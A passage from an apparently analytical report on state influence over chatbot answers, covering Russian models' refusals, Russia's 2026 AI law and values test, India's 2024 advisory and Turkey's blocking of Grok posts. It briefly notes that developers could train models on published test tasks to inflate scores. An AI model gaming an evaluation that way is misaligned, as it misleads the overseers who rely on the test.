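The study measured omission separately, using only replies that described the right person. It counted a fact as missing from a reply only if at least 80% of the models mentioned it. YandexGPT, Claude and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan had some of the higher omission rates, but they also wrote the shortest answers. YandexGPT's answers averaged 1,155 tokens and GigaChat's 2,357, so YandexGPT may have left out more simply because it wrote less. Most of the models were Western, which also makes a Russian model more likely to look like an outlier when the facts are disputed.

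Refusals cannot count as omissions under this method. If GigaChat refuses to discuss the most sensitive Russian politicians but describes the others fully, its omission rate will look low, so that rate has to be read alongside its refusal rate.

The study does not show why the companies' models refused, and it uses the word "censorship" without assuming intent. It also tested old models, YandexGPT 4 Lite and a preview version of GigaChat Max, and both companies have had time to change their filters since.

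### The laws that Russian developers face

Russia had no general AI law when the Ghent researchers ran their tests, so the refusals cannot be a response to one. But Russian companies already faced harsh speech laws. In March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia made it a crime to spread knowingly false information about its armed forces, with sentences of up to 15 years in the most serious cases. Other laws punish "discrediting" the army and spreading extremist material.

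These laws do not mention chatbots, and it is uncertain how a court would apply them to an answer that one person reads in private. But in December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for a YouTube broadcast about the killing of civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv. A chatbot that described the Bucha killings accurately would repeat much of what Yashin said, so a stock reply with a link to a search engine is much safer for a company whose managers live in Russia.

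This resembles how China delegates enforcement. But Russia, unlike China, has published no limit on how many permitted questions a model can refuse, so Russian developers have little official reason to avoid refusing too many.

Russia's first broad AI law came in 2026. A draft published on 18 March covered the development and use of AI in general, according to BGP Litigation's *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026). Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026) explains that the much narrower final text applies to "large foundation models", which have at least a billion parameters and can do many different tasks. The final text also drops a proposed category of "trusted" models. The lower house passed the law on 8 July, and Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the signed text appeared on 26 July.

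The law creates two official categories of model, sovereign and national. Both must comply with Russian law and with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". A presidential decree of November 2022 lists these values, which include patriotism, service to the fatherland, a strong family and historical memory, as well as human rights and mercy. The list is too general to determine what a chatbot should say about Stalin or same-sex couples.

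| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Russian company under Russian control | Russian company under Russian control |
| Foreign components | None | Allowed if they have an open-source licence |
| Training | Developer must be able to reproduce the whole process | Developer must control the model's essential characteristics |
| Servers | In Russia, owned by a Russian entity | In Russia, owned by a Russian entity |
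| Values check | Required | Required |

A company can still offer a chatbot in Russia without either status, because the law does not ban other models, including foreign ones (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, 2026). But the government may require sovereign or national models in certain cases. Officials have mainly talked about government information systems, though Thotahewage and Tarasenko warn that the final list of cases could be longer. Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026) also mentions "other sensitive sectors".

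Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the law as mainly an incentive for developers. Recognised models can get state support, and developers can train on protected works without infringing copyright if they obtained the copies lawfully or the works are freely available. These benefits could matter a great deal to Sberbank and Yandex, but a small company that sells a chatbot to shops might reasonably ignore the scheme.

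The rules on recognised models take effect on 1 March 2027. Systems that already use another model by then can keep it until 1 September 2032 if they process and store data in Russia. Some government offices may therefore not have to switch until more than five years after the rules take effect.

### The Russian values test

The law leaves the details of the values check to the government. In August 2026 officials and companies agreed that several independent laboratories could carry it out, according to CNews' *Российские ИИ будут проверять на духовность и нравственность* (2026), which cites the newspaper *Vedomosti*. By late November, a draft decree instead gave the job to one body, the Ivannikov Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences, with federal funding, according to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным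 ценностям* (2026).

Under the draft, a company that wants official status for its model would:

- disclose the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- confirm that its servers are in Russia;
- give the institute unlimited access to the model through its programming interface.

The institute would then give the model test tasks and compare its answers with reference data, partly by using other AI models as judges. TV Rain mentions no pass mark, so we don't know how strict the test would be. The choice of reference answers will matter most. If the reference answer on Bucha is the Defence Ministry's denial, a model that gives an accurate account will fail, even if it does well on questions about family life.

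Yandex may have a large part in that choice. CNews' *«Яндекс» создает тест для проверки ИИ на соответствие духовно-нравственным ценностям* (2026) reports that in August the company presented the government with a concept for a national dataset to test AI systems against spiritual and moral values. Chinese developers similarly helped write the standard they have to meet.

The draft also calls for publishing the test tasks and updating them no more than once a year. Publication would let outsiders see what the state considers a correct answer, which Chinese officials have never allowed for their own test questions. It would also make cheating easy, because developers could train their models on the published tasks. A good score might then be weak evidence of how a model handles other questions.

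The test covers a model's answers, and TV Rain's account of the draft includes no check of the training data. President Vladimir Putin has nevertheless described the problem as one of training, saying that a model trained on "alien values" imperceptibly passes them on to other people. Developers must be able to reproduce a sovereign model's training, so they will presumably keep records of their data, which officials could later ask to inspect. The state can also influence the data by supplying some of it, since the law gives developers access to government data for training. Waight and colleagues' experiment with Chinese state news suggests that this could affect a model's political answers if the supplied data included enough state media, but the law does not specify that it will.

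CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026) confirms that under the draft rules, national models may build on foreign open models, as long as a Russian company creates the national models and trains them in Russia. A developer could start from Qwen and get its Chinese political training along with its coding ability. A test of Russian values might not flag an official Chinese answer about Taiwan, or might even score it favorably.

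Like the American purchasing rules, Russia's scheme uses government business to influence what models say. But the American rules let vendors describe their own models and at least nominally protect neutrality, while a Russian state institute would test models for agreement with values the state has chosen.

### India: permission demanded, then dropped

India's dispute began in February 2024, when a journalist asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that critics had accused Modi of policies that some experts called fascist. Its answer to the same question about Donald Trump was more cautious. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister for information technology, said the answer about Modi broke Indian law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

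On 1 March, seven weeks before a general election was due to begin, the ministry sent platforms an advisory. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) lists the advisory's main demands: explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" models to Indian users, labels and a consent pop-up warning that answers may be wrong, and embedded data to trace AI-generated content. The ministry also told platforms not to let their systems permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of the electoral process. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done.

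The Gemini dispute was only one source of the advisory, which JSA's *MeitY’s advisory on deployment of AI models* traces partly to an earlier advisory on deepfakes, from December 2023. The bias clause closely fitted the Gemini case, but it had the same weakness that critics find in American neutrality rules. Gemini had reported a real criticism of Modi and attributed it to others. An official could call that biased, while a political scientist might object only that Gemini had treated Trump differently.

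The demand for permission, read literally, could have covered every chatbot, since all of them make mistakes. Chandrasekhar then said it applied only to large platforms, not to start-ups, although the advisory made no such exception. According to IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI*, this mismatch added to the confusion, as did undefined terms such as "untested" and "Indian Internet". Experts feared that waiting for permission would stifle smaller companies.

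The ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) says the change was presumably a response to industry concerns. The new text dropped the permission requirement and the status reports, but kept the instructions on bias and elections and still asked companies to label unreliable models. Nachiappan's *India's Nimble AI Approach* (2024) treats the reversal as a sign that the government can adapt quickly. India thus had a power like China's to approve models for only two weeks, and only on paper, because it lacked the tests and staff to use it.

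It is unclear how far the surviving instructions bind anyone. They rest on the due-diligence duties of online intermediaries, the companies that carry other people's content. A platform that neglects these duties can lose its protection from liability for what users post. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its developer may not be an intermediary. The EU had much the same difficulty classifying ChatGPT.

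India has not since passed a separate AI law. In its November 2025 governance guidelines, the ministry advised relying mainly on existing laws. Its amended rules for intermediaries, in force since 20 February 2026, require labels on realistic AI-generated images, audio and video, but not on a chatbot's written answers. They also give platforms three hours to remove unlawful content after an official order. Neither the labelling rules nor the 2024 advisories direct developers to screen training data for political content, though a company worried about the bias clause could choose to.

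The effect on models is hard to establish. On 12 March 2024, between the two advisories, Google announced that it was restricting Gemini's answers to election questions in India. Google had already said in December 2023, before the dispute over Gemini's answer about Modi, that it would limit such answers ahead of the 2024 elections, so the announcement is not clear evidence of a response to the government. The dispute may have made Google apply the limits more broadly in India. Testing this would require comparing Gemini's answers from before and after March 2024, and no such comparison appears to have been published.

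### Turkey: blocking answers after publication

Turkey restricted Grok's answers after they appeared on X. In early July 2025, X users who asked Grok questions in Turkish received abusive replies, some about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother. On 9 July a court blocked access to some of Grok's content. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reports that the authorities also complained of insults to Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey, and to religious values.

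The order applied to specific Grok posts rather than the whole chatbot. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reports that Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace issued the order and quotes the internet law scholar Yaman Akdeniz, who put the number of posts at about 50. Turkey could block individual posts because Grok replies publicly on X, where every post has its own address. A private conversation in Grok's app has no public address to block, so the same question there could still have produced the same insult.

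Ankara's chief prosecutor also opened a criminal investigation, which Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey bans content of X's AI chatbot Grok amid criminal probe* calls Turkey's first legal action against an AI chatbot. Insulting the president carries a prison sentence of one to four years under Article 299 of the penal code. It is not obvious whom prosecutors could charge, since Grok is software, xAI's staff are abroad, and the user who provoked the insult did not write it. If prosecutors pursued users, people in Turkey might become more careful about what they ask a chatbot, regardless of what the model would answer.

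The reported examples were mostly vulgar abuse, which many companies would remove under their own rules. But Turkey has used the same offence against journalists and ordinary critics of Erdoğan, and not only for swearing. Without the full list of posts, nobody can tell how many of the 50 were political criticism.

xAI does not seem to have commented publicly on the Turkish order. On 12 July it apologised for Grok's "horrific behavior" that week, which included praise for Adolf Hitler, and blamed a faulty update that had made Grok echo extreme posts by X users. Any correction to the update would probably have reduced the insults in Turkish as well, so a politer Grok after July would not prove that the court had changed it.

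A broader order followed two months later. On 11 September, EngelliWeb, a Turkish project that tracks internet bans, revealed that a court had ordered a block on Grok's entire X account, according to bne IntelliNews' *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*. The legal basis had changed from insult to Article 8/A of Turkey's internet law, which allows blocking to protect national security and public order, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account*. X had not carried out the order when Bianet published its report, and people in Turkey could still open the account.

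That delay shows the limits of blocking. Connections to X are encrypted, so a Turkish internet provider cannot normally block one account without blocking the whole site. The government must either get X's cooperation or cut off a service that millions of people use. Even a successful block affects only readers in Turkey. By contrast, the EU's investigation of Grok, which mainly concerns sexual images, could end in a fine and an order to change how the service works.

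Blocking could still influence a model indirectly if a company trained it to avoid the subject so that the company would not face another court case. When the Oversight Board tested Grok 4 Fast eight months after the first order, the model refused no questions, even about Turkey's leaders. This is some evidence against such an effect, but the Board did not ask in Turkish or from Turkey, so it would have missed any filter that X applied only there.

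Neither Turkish order concerned training data. A developer could comply with both by hiding Grok's public replies from readers in Turkey, without changing the model.
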